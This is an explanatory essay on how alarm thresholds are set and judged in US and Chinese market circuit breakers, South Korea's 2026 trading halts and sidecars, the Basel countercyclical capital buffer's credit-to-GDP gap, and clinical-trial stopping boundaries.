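| Date in March 2020 | When the index crossed 7% | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

The mechanism worked well. Exchanges halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended. But the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading manually, about a minute late each time.

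It is harder to tell whether the halts helped. At the SEC's request, the exchanges and their industry advisers formed a working group, which reported in March 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, citing mainly a fall in the volatility of quoted prices after trading resumed. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) called this evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Volatility also normally falls after the first part of the morning, with or without a halt, and in some stocks it seemed to rise after the market reopened.

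The evidence that the halts did no harm was better. A halt at the start of the day could keep investors away from the auctions that set opening prices. The working group found that the combined volume in the opening auctions and the auctions after the halts was about the same as in the opening auctions of January 2020.

Some members of an earlier task force at first questioned whether halts so soon after the opening made sense, and considered starting the rule at 9:45 a.m. or using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. They decided against both, partly because the start of the day is often the most volatile period. They also asked the Chicago exchange to change its overnight limit on S&P 500 futures. The futures could not trade more than 5% down, so nobody could see before the opening whether the market was heading for a 7% fall. The exchange widened the limit to 7% in October 2020.

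### Was there a magnet effect at 7%?

In 2016, a subcommittee advising the regulator proposed raising the first trigger back to 10%, because evidence from China suggested that a 7% limit attracted selling, known as a magnet effect. The working group rejected the proposal. It found that the S&P 500 had fallen by 7% or more during the day only 16 times since 1962, including four days in March 2020. On all four, the index kept falling after the halt, to lows that were not close to 7%. On 11 March it fell 6.07%, short of the trigger, and then rebounded. The group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%.

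The continued falls are weak evidence against a magnet effect, which concerns how quickly prices fall before a halt. A market with a long way to fall could still have reached the 7% threshold sooner because traders were hurrying to get out. To test this, researchers would need to compare selling when prices were just above the threshold with selling on similar days when no halt was possible.

The magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt, would have been hard to observe on three of the four days. On 16 March, the index crossed the threshold in the first second, before most S&P 500 stocks had opened. It approached a 7% fall gradually during normal trading only on 18 March. Even if there was clearly no magnet effect that day, a single such result is statistically consistent with the effect appearing on as many as 95% of similar days. The near miss on 11 March adds a little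 evidence, but the index stopped almost a full percentage point above the threshold, which may not have been close enough to trigger the effect.

The exchanges also had an interest in the result, because they were judging their own rule and recommending that it become permanent. This probably matters less than the small sample. Exchanges earn money from trading, so they have no obvious reason to favour a lower threshold, and the one member who had served on the 2016 subcommittee changed their mind after seeing the data. The wording of the conclusion matters more than the exchanges' interest. In its filing, the New York Stock Exchange says that the evidence does not support a magnet effect, whereas the SEC, in its order, describes the study as finding support for the absence of one. The exchange's wording is fair, but four days are too few to establish that there is no magnet effect.

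The traders' reports from 1997 may be compatible with the working group's finding. In 1997, anyone who failed to sell before the second halt had to wait until the next day, while in 2020 the wait was 15 minutes. Traders have much less reason to hurry if they can soon trade again, so a shorter halt may reduce both the magnet effect and the direct harm of a false alarm. If so, the magnet effect should be strongest near today's 20% trigger, which closes the market for the day. The working group drew no conclusion about that trigger because the index had never come close to it under the new rules.

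### Rarity as the standard

No regulator published a target for false halts or estimated how often each threshold would catch a real breakdown. They asked instead how often the market had fallen that far before. In 1996, the SEC wanted halts only in declines of historic proportions. Its staff criticised the 1997 threshold because the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days. When the regulator approved the 7% threshold in 2012, it expected halts to remain "a relatively rare event" and counted 13 days since 1962 that would have qualified. (The working group's later count implies 12 before March 2020, and neither source explains the difference.)

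Regulators judged similar frequencies differently. Falls would have reached one threshold on eleven days between 1945 and 1997, about once every five years, and the SEC's staff thought that was too often. The SEC accepted another threshold that would have been reached on thirteen days between 1962 and 2012, about once every four years. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the first seems to cover falls over a whole day and the second includes falls that reversed before the close. Even so, rarity alone can't explain the different judgments. The second threshold's shorter halt is a better explanation, because thirteen halts of 15 minutes would have stopped trading for a little over three hours in 50 years, about half a trading day.

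Using past frequency limits the false-positive rate. There were roughly 12,700 trading days in those 50 years, so even if all 13 halts had been false alarms, the rule would have fired on only about 0.1% of harmless days. But the false alarm ratio, the share of halts that were false alarms, could have been anywhere from zero to 100%, because the count doesn't show how many of the 13 halts came when trading was about to break down. A threshold chosen for rarity can also miss real emergencies. The 10% trigger was rarer than the 7% one and did not halt trading in the flash crash.

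The average frequency of halts can also be misleading, because large falls come in clusters. A rule that halts trading once every four years on average did so four times in ten days in March 2020, when each halt was much less surprising than the historical count suggests.

### The permanent rules

The regulator made the 2012 thresholds permanent in March 2022 and required more testing and review. The exchanges must send it an analysis within six months of any halt. They must also review the circuit breaker whenever the market falls more than 5%, but must submit a report only if they recommend a change. This may help prevent the neglect of the early 1990s, when the expected quarterly reviews produced no changes to the thresholds.

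The working group also looked at how reliable the index was. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the S&P 500 separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London, so a failure at one site need not affect the others. But because one company runs all three, a shared error could make them produce the same wrong number, as with the American missile warning displays. The company said it intended to have a separate organisation calculate the index as well.

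The 5% reviews provide a record of days when the trigger came close to firing but did not, which a log of halts would leave out. On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell about 6%, enough to require a review but not a halt. Comparing such days with days when the index went on to fall 7% would test the magnet effect better than looking only at the halts.

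## Circuit breakers in China in 2016 and South Korea in 2026

China's market-wide circuit breaker closed the market early on two of the four trading days it was in force, before the regulator dropped it. Circuit breakers had halted South Korea's main market only six times before 2026, then halted it 11 times by early November of that year. The Korean exchange has kept its rules, although critics increasingly doubt that such frequent alarms do any good.

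### Four days in January

The CSI 300, which covers about 70% of China's stock market by value, fell 45% between June and August 2015. In September, the China Securities Regulatory Commission asked for public comment on a circuit breaker, which it introduced on 1 January 2016. A 5% move from the previous close, up or down, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times when the index hit each level.

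| Date in January 2016 | 5% fall | Trading resumed | 7% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1:12 p.m. | About 1:27 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. |
| 7 | 9:42 a.m. | About 9:57 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January, investors could trade for about 13 minutes of a normal four-hour day. The regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

The regulator could have foreseen much of this by back-testing the rule, which means applying the proposed threshold to past data. This required only a record of prices, which the regulator already had when it opened its consultation. By one count, the rule would have been triggered about 20 times in the summer of 2015, or on nearly one trading day in three. In the United States, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission had thought once every five years was too often.

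A count of past firings isn't enough to choose a threshold, because a halt might have helped on some of those 20 days. Back-testing also uses prices from a market without a halt rule. If the possibility of a halt makes traders sell sooner, the rule will fire more often in practice than in the back-test. A back-test can therefore show that a threshold is much too sensitive, but a good result doesn't prove that it is safe.

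### How a halt can attract prices

The theory of the magnet effect goes back to a 1994 paper by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, which Jian and colleagues summarise. It concerns traders who have no special information about what shares are worth but need to trade for other reasons. For example, a fund may have to sell a large holding today because its investors want their money back. Selling everything at once would push the price down, so the fund would normally sell half now and half later. If the market might close before the second sale, the fund has a reason to sell everything now.

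The fund is in effect applying the cost-loss rule. Suppose selling now costs it an extra 0.3% of the holding, and being shut out until tomorrow would cost it 3%. It should then sell now if the chance of closure exceeds 10%. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and cost 0.5%, it should sell now only if the chance exceeds 60%.

When the fund sells, the price falls and a halt becomes more likely. That may persuade another trader, who was waiting for the chance of a halt to reach 15%, to sell too, which lowers the price further. Each is acting sensibly, but together they may cause a halt that would not otherwise have happened.

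Placing two thresholds close together makes this much worse. Suppose trading has just resumed with the index down 5%, and the index's movement over the rest of the day has a standard deviation of 2% with no tendency up or down. The chance that the index will reach 7% down is about 32%, so the fund should sell at once. If the second threshold were six points below the first, as in the American rules, the chance would be only about 0.3%. China's thresholds were two points apart, and reaching the second closed the market for the day.

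Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing have modelled another source of pressure, borrowing. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. They can't sell while the market is closed, so a large loss during a halt could ruin them. As a halt gets closer, they therefore sell shares to reduce their borrowing, and the pessimists will buy only at a lower price. Prices near the threshold become lower and more volatile, and both changes make a halt more likely.

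### What the Chinese data show

Jian and colleagues tested for a magnet effect using index futures, contracts that let traders bet on the index or insure against its movements. Their data covered the last ten trading days before the rule and the four days under it, recorded every second, and they divided it into one-minute intervals. They checked whether, as the index approached the 5% trigger, prices became more likely to fall, more volatile, or more likely to jump. A jump is a sudden move too large for the current level of volatility to explain.

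They found a magnet effect only for jumps. In CSI 300 futures, jumps occurred in 13 of 2,700 minutes before the rule (0.48%) and in 10 of 624 minutes under it (1.60%), and their average size rose from 0.08% to 0.21%. During the four days, jumps became more likely as the index neared the trigger, even after adjusting for volatility, liquidity and the previous return. The probability of a fall and the level of volatility did not change significantly, so a study that measured only those two would have found no magnet effect.

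Ten jumps are very few to fit a model to, and the index reached the trigger on only two days. The comparison with December is also weak because the market was calmer then. Jian and colleagues say that no major economic news came out during the four days, but China's central bank set the yuan noticeably lower on the morning of 7 January, which may have frightened investors regardless of the halt rules.

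Their better comparison is with a control period that had no circuit breaker but included a price move large enough to have triggered one. In that period, distance from the would-be trigger had no significant effect on jumps. This suggests that the circuit breaker, and not just the fall in prices, affected jumps. But the comparison doesn't prove it, because an effect of about the same size can be significant in one period and not in another.

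Jian and colleagues also left out all data after the first halt on each day, so their study doesn't cover the approach to 7%, where the theory predicts the strongest effect. On 7 January, the market's loss grew from 5% to 7% in about a minute of trading. Traders may have rushed to get out before the close, or, more simply, sell orders may have built up during the 15-minute halt and arrived together.

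Research on other markets is divided too. Jian and colleagues cite three studies that found no magnet effect and several that found one, but most of these examined price limits on single stocks because market-wide halts are rare. Goldstein and Kavajecz's 2004 study did examine a market-wide halt, on the New York Stock Exchange in October 1997, and found behaviour consistent with the effect. The American working group that studied the halts of March 2020 found no support for it at the 7% threshold, but those halts lasted only 15 minutes, which gave traders less reason to rush to trade before them.

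The data also suggest that the 5% halts were false alarms, if a circuit breaker is meant for moments when buyers disappear. Demand for immediate trades rose before the halts, but the supply of orders waiting at the best prices did not change significantly, so buyers were apparently still there. However, the futures market was very thin, with an average of fewer than four contracts on offer at the best prices, and conditions in the shares themselves may have been different.

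### Eleven halts in Seoul

South Korea halts trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8% down for one minute. A ten-minute auction then sets the reopening prices. According to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), there are further triggers at 15% and 20%, and only the 20% trigger closes the market for the day. When the first trigger is hit, a Korean trader is therefore much less likely to be shut out overnight than a Chinese trader was in 2016.

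The halt on 26 June 2026 was the fifth of the year and the eleventh since the mechanism began, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (2026). Trading was halted again on 7, 13, 28 and 29 July, 15 October and 6 November. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026) counts the November halt as the eleventh of the year, which would make it the seventeenth ever, but the news agency Yonhap counted it as the tenth of the year. The counts seem to have differed since July. IBTimes Australia's *South Korea's KOSPI Plunges 10.84% in Historic Crash* called the halt on 28 July the eighth of the year, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), a Yonhap report, gave the same number to the halt on the 29th.

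Thailand also halts trading at a fall of 8%, but it had only one halt, on 4 March 2026. The KOSPI had its steepest fall of the year on the same day, after war broke out in Iran. Several of the later Korean halts followed bad news about computer chips or spending on artificial intelligence, which presumably mattered less to the Thai market. The same threshold can produce far more alarms in a market where large falls are more common.

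Korea's index is also unusually concentrated. Two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, make up more than half of its weight, according to IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. If companies worth half the index fall 12% and all the others fall 4%, the index falls 8% and trading stops in every share. A halt may reflect news about two companies more than a general panic.

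It is tempting to judge the halts by what prices did next.

| Halt in 2026 | Fall at the close |
|---|---|
| 26 June | 5.81% |
| 28 July | 10.84% |
| 15 October | 7.57% |
| 6 November | 6.02% |

On three of these four days, the index finished above the level that had triggered the halt. This could easily have happened by chance if the halts had no effect, because a price with no tendency up or down is equally likely to finish above or below a level once it touches it. On 6 November, the government also held an emergency meeting during the day, which could account for some of the recovery.

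### A hundred sidecars

Korea has a weaker alarm, the sidecar, which is much more frequent. It suspends program trading (automated orders for many shares at once) for five minutes. On the main market, it goes off when futures on the KOSPI 200 index rise or fall 5% and stay there for a minute. It blocks only program orders in the direction of the move, so individuals can keep trading. The smaller Kosdaq market has a similar rule, which requires a 6% move in futures and a 3% move in the index.

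*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) dates the current sidecar criteria to 2001. The KOSPI had 26 sidecars in 2008, during the global financial crisis, and 49 in 2026 by late September. *벌써 101번째 사이드카 …‘미장’ 외국인 피리 소리에 ‘춤바람’ 난 ‘국장’* (홍, 2026) reports that the year's 100th and 101st sidecars across the KOSPI and Kosdaq came 22 minutes apart on the morning of 24 November. Another came the next day. *코스피 사이드카 102회 발동, 30년 만에 기록적 변동성 장세*, a report from the aggregator Head Topics that misprints the year as 2024, counts 62 of the 102 on the KOSPI and 40 on the Kosdaq, with exactly half triggered by rising prices.

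Sidecars are a poor guide to whether a full halt is coming. The KOSPI had 33 sidecars for falling prices and 11 full halts, so most of those sidecars came without a full halt. A sidecar can also come after a full halt. *급락에 코스피 매도 사이드카 발동* (이, 2026) reported that on 8 June the sidecar fired as soon as the full halt ended. The same thing happened on 6 November. Sidecars are meant to stop a shock in futures from spreading to shares through automated trading, not to predict a crash, so this doesn't show that they fail.

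Critics doubt that they achieve this purpose either. The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026) reports two of their main objections. Orders build up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterwards, and investors hurry to trade before the pause begins (the magnet effect). On 28 and 29 July, sidecars fired early in the day and the market kept falling until it reached a full halt. Shin Se-don, an economist at Sookmyung Women's University, thought the falls were an unavoidable correction of an overheated market, and pointed out that nobody had complained while prices were rising abnormally.

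Another worry is the cry-wolf effect. 이 (2026), in *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다*, warns that investors may come to treat an alarm that sounds every other day as noise. This objection conflicts with the one about the magnet effect, since an investor who ignores sidecars has no reason to hurry before one, though each could be true of different investors. But unlike a tornado warning, a sidecar takes effect whether or not people take it seriously, because it blocks program orders. If repetition weakens it, that should be only by changing how people interpret the pause.

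The Korea Exchange has declined to abolish the sidecar for now. 박 (2026), in *"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*, reports that the exchange defended the mechanism as a way to block shocks between the futures and share markets, while experts wanted new criteria or abolition. The exchange's argument explains the sidecar's purpose but does not show whether it works. In late November, sidecars were still firing at the 5% threshold.

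Regulators concentrated on the causes of volatility instead. After a run of ten trading days in July on which at least one of the two markets had a sidecar, they brought forward tougher rules, including higher minimum deposits, on funds that use borrowing to magnify bets on a single stock, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market*. If the rules work, there will be fewer large swings, so the same threshold will produce fewer alarms without an increase in missed ones.

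The United States scrapped its own sidecar in 1999. After a sharp move in a major stock, Hong Kong lets trading continue within a fixed price band for five minutes while investors reassess. This should weaken the magnet effect, although traders may still rush to trade if they expect the price to get stuck at the edge of the band.

### Can a real fall be a false alarm?

Every Korean halt followed a real fall of 8%. If the rule exists to detect such falls, it could not have given a false alarm, because the fall that triggers it is also the event it detects. If it exists, like the American rule, to stop trading from breaking down, a halt during an orderly fall is a false alarm. Closing prices can't show whether a fall was orderly. That would require records of how many buyers remained, how far apart buying and selling prices were, and whether orders were going through.

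Sidecars have the same problem. Im notes that it is hard, from the trigger alone, to tell a real risk of disruption from a brief gap between futures and share prices or the effect of one large program trade. A sidecar set off by a single large trade is a false alarm even though the futures did move 5%.

The exchange could test whether sidecars still work by comparing them with moves that almost triggered one. If share prices are as volatile in the half-hour after a 5% move in futures as after a 4.8% move with no pause, the sidecar probably has no effect. If sidecars calmed the market in January but not in November, they may have lost their effect through repetition, though the exchange would have to allow for how much the market had changed. To look for a magnet effect, it could check whether futures move from 4% to 5% faster than from 3% to 4%.

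Sidecars are common enough for this kind of test to be useful, but full halts are too rare. Even if trading had clearly become calmer after eight of the KOSPI's 11 halts in 2026, the true share of halts followed by calmer trading could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 94%.

The exchange would also need to back-test a new threshold over more than one year. In 2026, the KOSPI more than doubled from its level at the end of 2025 and then lost nearly half its value, so a threshold high enough to make alarms rare that year might almost never fire in a normal one. The exchange could instead tie the threshold to recent volatility, so that it fires on moves that are unusual for the time. But it would then allow the largest falls during a crisis, when trading may be most likely to break down.

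## The capital buffer for banks and its credit-gap trigger

Bank regulators already compare their signal with past experience, as a circuit breaker tied to recent volatility would. Their trigger guides the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up when credit grows unusually fast and may use in a downturn. Capital is money that shareholders have put into a bank or left there as profit, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors. A bank that has lost much of its capital may cut lending to stay above its legal minimum, which makes a recession worse. If regulators release the buffer, the bank can absorb the losses and keep lending.

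The international rules for the buffer come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010). The committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, mainly wanted to keep credit flowing in a crisis, and treated any slowing of a credit boom as a side benefit. A false alarm leaves banks with more capital than they needed, which may make loans more expensive but is less disruptive than closing a market or evacuating a city. Banks get up to 12 months to raise the capital, so a signal that comes only when the crisis begins is a missed alarm.

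### From credit to a capital requirement

The signal is the credit-to-GDP gap. Regulators add up all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, divide it by a year's GDP, and subtract the ratio's long-run trend. They calculate the trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, which fits a line that stays close to the data without bending much. A parameter called lambda sets the penalty for bending. The committee chose 400,000, a very high value that suits credit cycles about four times as long as ordinary business cycles. The trend at each date uses only data up to that date.

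Below a gap of 2 percentage points, the guide gives no buffer. At 10 points or more it gives 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

In the first quarter of 2006, British credit was £1,708 billion and annual GDP was £1,271 billion, a ratio of 134.3%. The trend was 128.1%, so the gap was 6.2 percentage points. Under the guide, that gap meant a buffer of 1.31%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have needed about £1.3 billion of extra capital.

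| UK quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap (points) | Buffer from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2004 | 122.7% | 121.8% | 0.9 | 0% |
| Q3 2004 | 125.4% | 122.6% | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| Q1 2006 | 134.3% | 128.1% | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| Q3 2007 (crisis begins) | 150.3% | 136.3% | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| Q1 2009 | 171.3% | 147.5% | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap first reached 10 points in the third quarter of 2006. With a year's notice, British banks would have had to hold the full buffer just as the crisis began.

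### Why 2 and 10

The Basel Committee wanted a lower threshold that the gap would cross at least two to three years before a crisis but not in normal times. It wanted an upper threshold low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before major crises, such as Japan's in the 1990s. It compared possible values with the gaps that had preceded past crises. It reported that a lower threshold of 2 and an upper threshold of 10 gave a robust trade-off between missed crises and false alarms, but it set no acceptable rate for either. In *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer*, a study by a European expert group, Detken, Weeken and colleagues (2014) called the committee's method of turning gaps into buffers "ad hoc".

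Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared indicators and thresholds more formally in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*. They worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. They used the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-positive rate divided by the share of crises caught, and counted a signal as correct if a crisis began within three years. Their results for the credit gap cover 36 crises.

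| Threshold (points) | Crises caught | Crises missed | False-positive rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 11% | 38% | 43% |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| 6 | 75% | 25% | 21% | 28% |
| 8 | 69% | 31% | 16% | 23% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 11% | 16% |
| 12 | 53% | 47% | 8% | 14% |
| 14 | 42% | 58% | 5% | 13% |

The threshold with the lowest ratio in the table misses most crises. Drehmann and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest ratio among thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises, and found it at 10 points. None of the other indicators they tested did as well on the full data.

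The two-thirds requirement reflects a preference between missed alarms and false alarms. With the same table, requiring three-quarters would give a threshold of 6, and requiring half would give 12. Testing such alternatives did not change the main conclusions, but those were about which indicator was best, not where to set its threshold.

### Putting a weight on missed crises

A loss function makes the preference explicit. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, used one to choose thresholds for predicting asset-price booms that end in weak growth, rather than banking crises:

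loss = θ × share of events missed + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate.

The weight θ (theta) ranges from 0, for someone who cares only about false alarms, to 1, for someone who cares only about missed events. Applying the formula to the BIS error rates shows how much the weight matters.

| Weight on missed crises | Loss at 2 points | At 4 | At 6 | At 10 | At 14 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
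| 0.15 | 0.340 | 0.272 | 0.216 | 0.143 | 0.130 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.220 | 0.315 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 0.232 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.342 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.191 | 0.206 | 0.238 | 0.264 | 0.421 | 2 |

Raising the weight from 0.50 to 0.55 moves the best threshold from 10 points to 4. The losses at those thresholds are nearly equal, so the formula gives little reason to prefer either, but the choice would matter to banks because the false-positive rate is 29% at 4 points and 11% at 10.

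Equal weights imply that missing a pre-crisis quarter is worse than a false alarm, because the formula uses error rates and harmless quarters far outnumber those before a crisis. If three years in every 20 come shortly before a crisis, then under the cost-loss rule equal weights make sense only if missing a pre-crisis quarter is nearly six times as bad as a false alarm in a harmless one.

Alessi and Detken thought central bankers had in practice given missed events a weight below 0.5. A central banker who spoiled a boom because of a false alarm would face public anger, while one who missed a boom could still cut interest rates afterwards. Five years later, Detken and colleagues assumed a weight of at least 0.5, reasoning that the financial crisis had made officials more worried about missing the next one.

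With equal weights, the European group's best threshold was 2.7 points, not 10. The group used different countries and scored the signals differently. The BIS researchers scored each crisis as caught or missed, whereas the European group scored every quarter from five years to one year before a crisis. A late signal misses many of those quarters, so the second method favours a lower threshold. At 2.7 points, the gap signalled in 86% of pre-crisis quarters and 39% of the others. Since only 362 of the 1,652 quarters came before a crisis, about 62% of the signals were false, which is not far below the false-alarm ratio for American tornado warnings.

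Alessi and Detken also measured an indicator's usefulness, which is how much it reduces the loss compared with ignoring it. Someone who ignores it can assume either that a crisis is never coming, for a loss of θ, or that one always is, for a loss of 1 − θ. Based on the BIS figures, the credit gap reduces the loss by 0.28 when θ is 0.5 but by only 0.02 when θ is 0.15, so an official who strongly dislikes false alarms gains almost nothing from it.

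### Missed crises and very long alarms

In four of the 24 crises that the Basel Committee examined, the gap averaged less than 2 points in each of the three preceding years. Three of the four were in Germany, Switzerland and Japan in 2007 and 2008. Germany's gap averaged about −11 points in the year before its crisis, because its banks had made their bad investments abroad while credit at home was weak.

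The buffer's design partly deals with this problem. Each bank's requirement is an average of the buffers in the countries where it lends, weighted by how much it lends in each. The American gap was above 10 points in the year before the crisis, so a German bank with a fifth of its lending in the United States would have needed a buffer of 0.5%. That would have given some protection, but not much for a bank with large American losses.

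False alarms are harder to count. Australia's gap averaged more than 10 points every year from 2004 to 2008, and no banking crisis followed. Spain's rose from about 20 points in 2004 to 50 in 2009, and the committee's table, compiled in 2010, records no Spanish crisis in those years either. In 2012, Spain had to ask other euro-area countries for up to €100 billion to rescue its banks. China's gap was about 30 points in early 2016, but no systemic banking crisis followed within three years, and the property slump of 2021 fell outside that period.

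Drehmann and colleagues argue that some statistical false alarms are useful warnings that came too early, or warnings of strains that never became a full crisis. Spain's experience supports this view. But if a warning counts as correct whenever any serious strain follows, no matter how much later, almost no alarm can be false. A three-year limit is arbitrary, but nobody could test the guide without some limit.

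A long boom also distorts the trend. Detken and colleagues found that Ireland's gap would have been positive for more than 20 years, because the trend adjusted slowly to a ratio that had fallen and then risen. A filter gives the same result whether credit is growing because more people have sensible mortgages or because banks are lending recklessly.

The trend eventually rises, which causes the opposite problem. Britain's trend rose from about 110% of GDP at the start of 1999 to almost 150% by mid-2009. Credit would then have had to exceed 151.7% of GDP to produce a signal, more than the 150.3% at which the crisis had begun. After a crash, credit can therefore grow quickly from its new low for years before the gap turns positive.

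The credit gap is also a poor signal for releasing the buffer. Britain's gap kept rising until early 2009, partly because GDP was falling, so the guide would have kept the buffer at its maximum when banks most needed to use it. Market measures such as credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, react faster but produce many false signals. The committee therefore left the timing of a release to judgment.

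### The defence of the guide

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) objected that the trend changes substantially once later data arrive, so regulators act on a gap that may later look quite different. Drehmann and colleagues replied that what matters is whether the gap available at the time predicts crises. They also tested a trend calculated with later data. On all 36 crises, its best noise-to-signal ratio was 17%, against 16% for the ordinary trend. On the 18 crises with complete data for every indicator, using later data reduced the ratio from 15% to 10%. They called this improvement marginal, which seems too dismissive, though regulators could not have had the later data at the time.

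Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept that many criticisms have merit but argue that some critics misunderstand the buffer's purpose. For example, critics point out that the gap tends to be high when GDP growth is low. That would be a serious fault in a tool for smoothing the business cycle, but the buffer is meant to protect banks from credit booms, which last longer and don't coincide with ordinary recessions.

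The claim that the gap is a good single indicator has fairly strong support. The European group tested it independently on a different set of countries and tried other versions of the gap, but none was significantly better. It also found that combining the gap with other variables, such as house prices and debt payments, reduced false alarms. Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima (2017) found indicators with lower noise-to-signal ratios than the gap in 34 countries. But researchers mostly chose these thresholds using the same crises they tested them on, so the error rates may be worse in future. *Credit Cycles and the Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, a 2018 report on eight Asian economies, found that the size of the buffer depended on the measure of credit and the filter.

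Regulators must calculate and publish the guide, but may set a different buffer if they explain why. The committee rejected a strict rule at the proposal stage because, as *Crisis Aftermath* quotes it, nobody could be confident that the variables would not "send out false signals".

### A buffer for normal times

Britain has openly departed from the guide. In 2016, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said it expected to set a buffer of about 1% when risks were neither high nor low, and in 2019 it raised that figure to 2%. The British credit gap was well below zero in both years, so the guide called for no buffer. Other countries have adopted the same policy, known as a positive neutral buffer, and the Basel Committee supported it in 2022. Countries with this policy normally depart from the guide whenever the gap is small.

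The pandemic strengthened the case for this approach. In March 2020, banks faced possible heavy losses from a shock that no credit indicator could have predicted, because it did not come from a credit boom. Britain cut its buffer from 1% to zero that month, but countries that had waited for a signal before building a buffer had none to release.

A standing buffer is costly in every harmless year but limits the damage from a missed alarm. Suppose regulators raise the buffer to the full 2.5% once the gap reaches 10 points, and the BIS error rates apply. If the buffer is otherwise zero, banks will hold an average of about 1.7% when a crisis comes and 0.3% in harmless periods. With a standing buffer of 1%, the averages rise to 2.0% and 1.2%. Most of the extra capital sits unused in harmless periods, but banks never enter a crisis with a buffer below 1%. Because a missed alarm then does less harm,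 regulators can justify a higher threshold for raising the buffer.

Britain's buffer returned to 2% in July 2023 and stayed there through 2025. Spain raised its buffer from zero to 0.5% in October 2025 and planned to raise it to 1% in October 2026. The United States had not set a buffer above zero by the end of 2025.

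## How stopping boundaries in clinical trials limit false positives

Statisticians who design clinical trials first fix the false-positive rate, usually at 5%, and then calculate thresholds that produce it. The Basel Committee, by contrast, picked thresholds for its capital buffer without setting an acceptable rate of false alarms.

A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo, and compares the results. An interim analysis is a planned look at those results before the trial is complete. The stopping boundary, set in advance for each look, is how strong the evidence must be for the trial to stop early. A false alarm here is a claim that the treatments differ when they do not, and a missed alarm is a failure to detect a treatment that works.

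The main reason to check a trial's results before it ends is ethical. Patients join over months or years, and the later ones may receive a treatment that the earlier results already show to be worse. In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock called fixed-size trials unjustified on these grounds. Checking the results after every patient was often impracticable, so he proposed checking after each of several equal-sized groups of patients. An independent committee normally checks the results so that the doctors running the trial don't learn which treatment is ahead.

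### Why five looks turn 5% into 14%

The signal in a trial is a test statistic, Z, which is the difference in outcomes between the two groups of patients divided by the typical size of a chance difference. If the treatments are equally good, Z has a 5% chance of being above 1.96 or below −1.96. A researcher who tests the data once and claims a difference only if Z passes one of these limits therefore has a false-positive rate of 5%.

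In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated looks at the data raise the false-positive rate. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, they found that with equally spaced looks the rate rises to 14.2% after five looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000.

The formula for the test statistic shows why. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, write the statistic at look k as

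Z(k) = [Z*(1) + Z*(2) + … + Z*(k)] ÷ √k,

where Z*(1) is the result from the first group of patients alone, Z*(2) the result from the second, and so on. If the treatment does nothing, each group's result is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of k such numbers has a standard deviation of √k, and dividing by √k brings it back to 1. Z therefore has a 5% chance of falling beyond 1.96 at every look, however much data has accumulated, and one such look is enough for a false alarm.

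Five independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The rate is lower here because each look reuses the earlier data. The correlation between Z at the fourth look and Z at the fifth is √(4/5), or about 0.89, so a trial that has no false alarm at the fourth look will probably have none at the fifth. The rate depends on how the looks are spaced, and it approaches 22.6% if each look adds so much new data that the earlier data hardly matter. Lydersen (2010), in *Interim analysis and early termination of trials*, gives 22.6% as the worst case for five looks.

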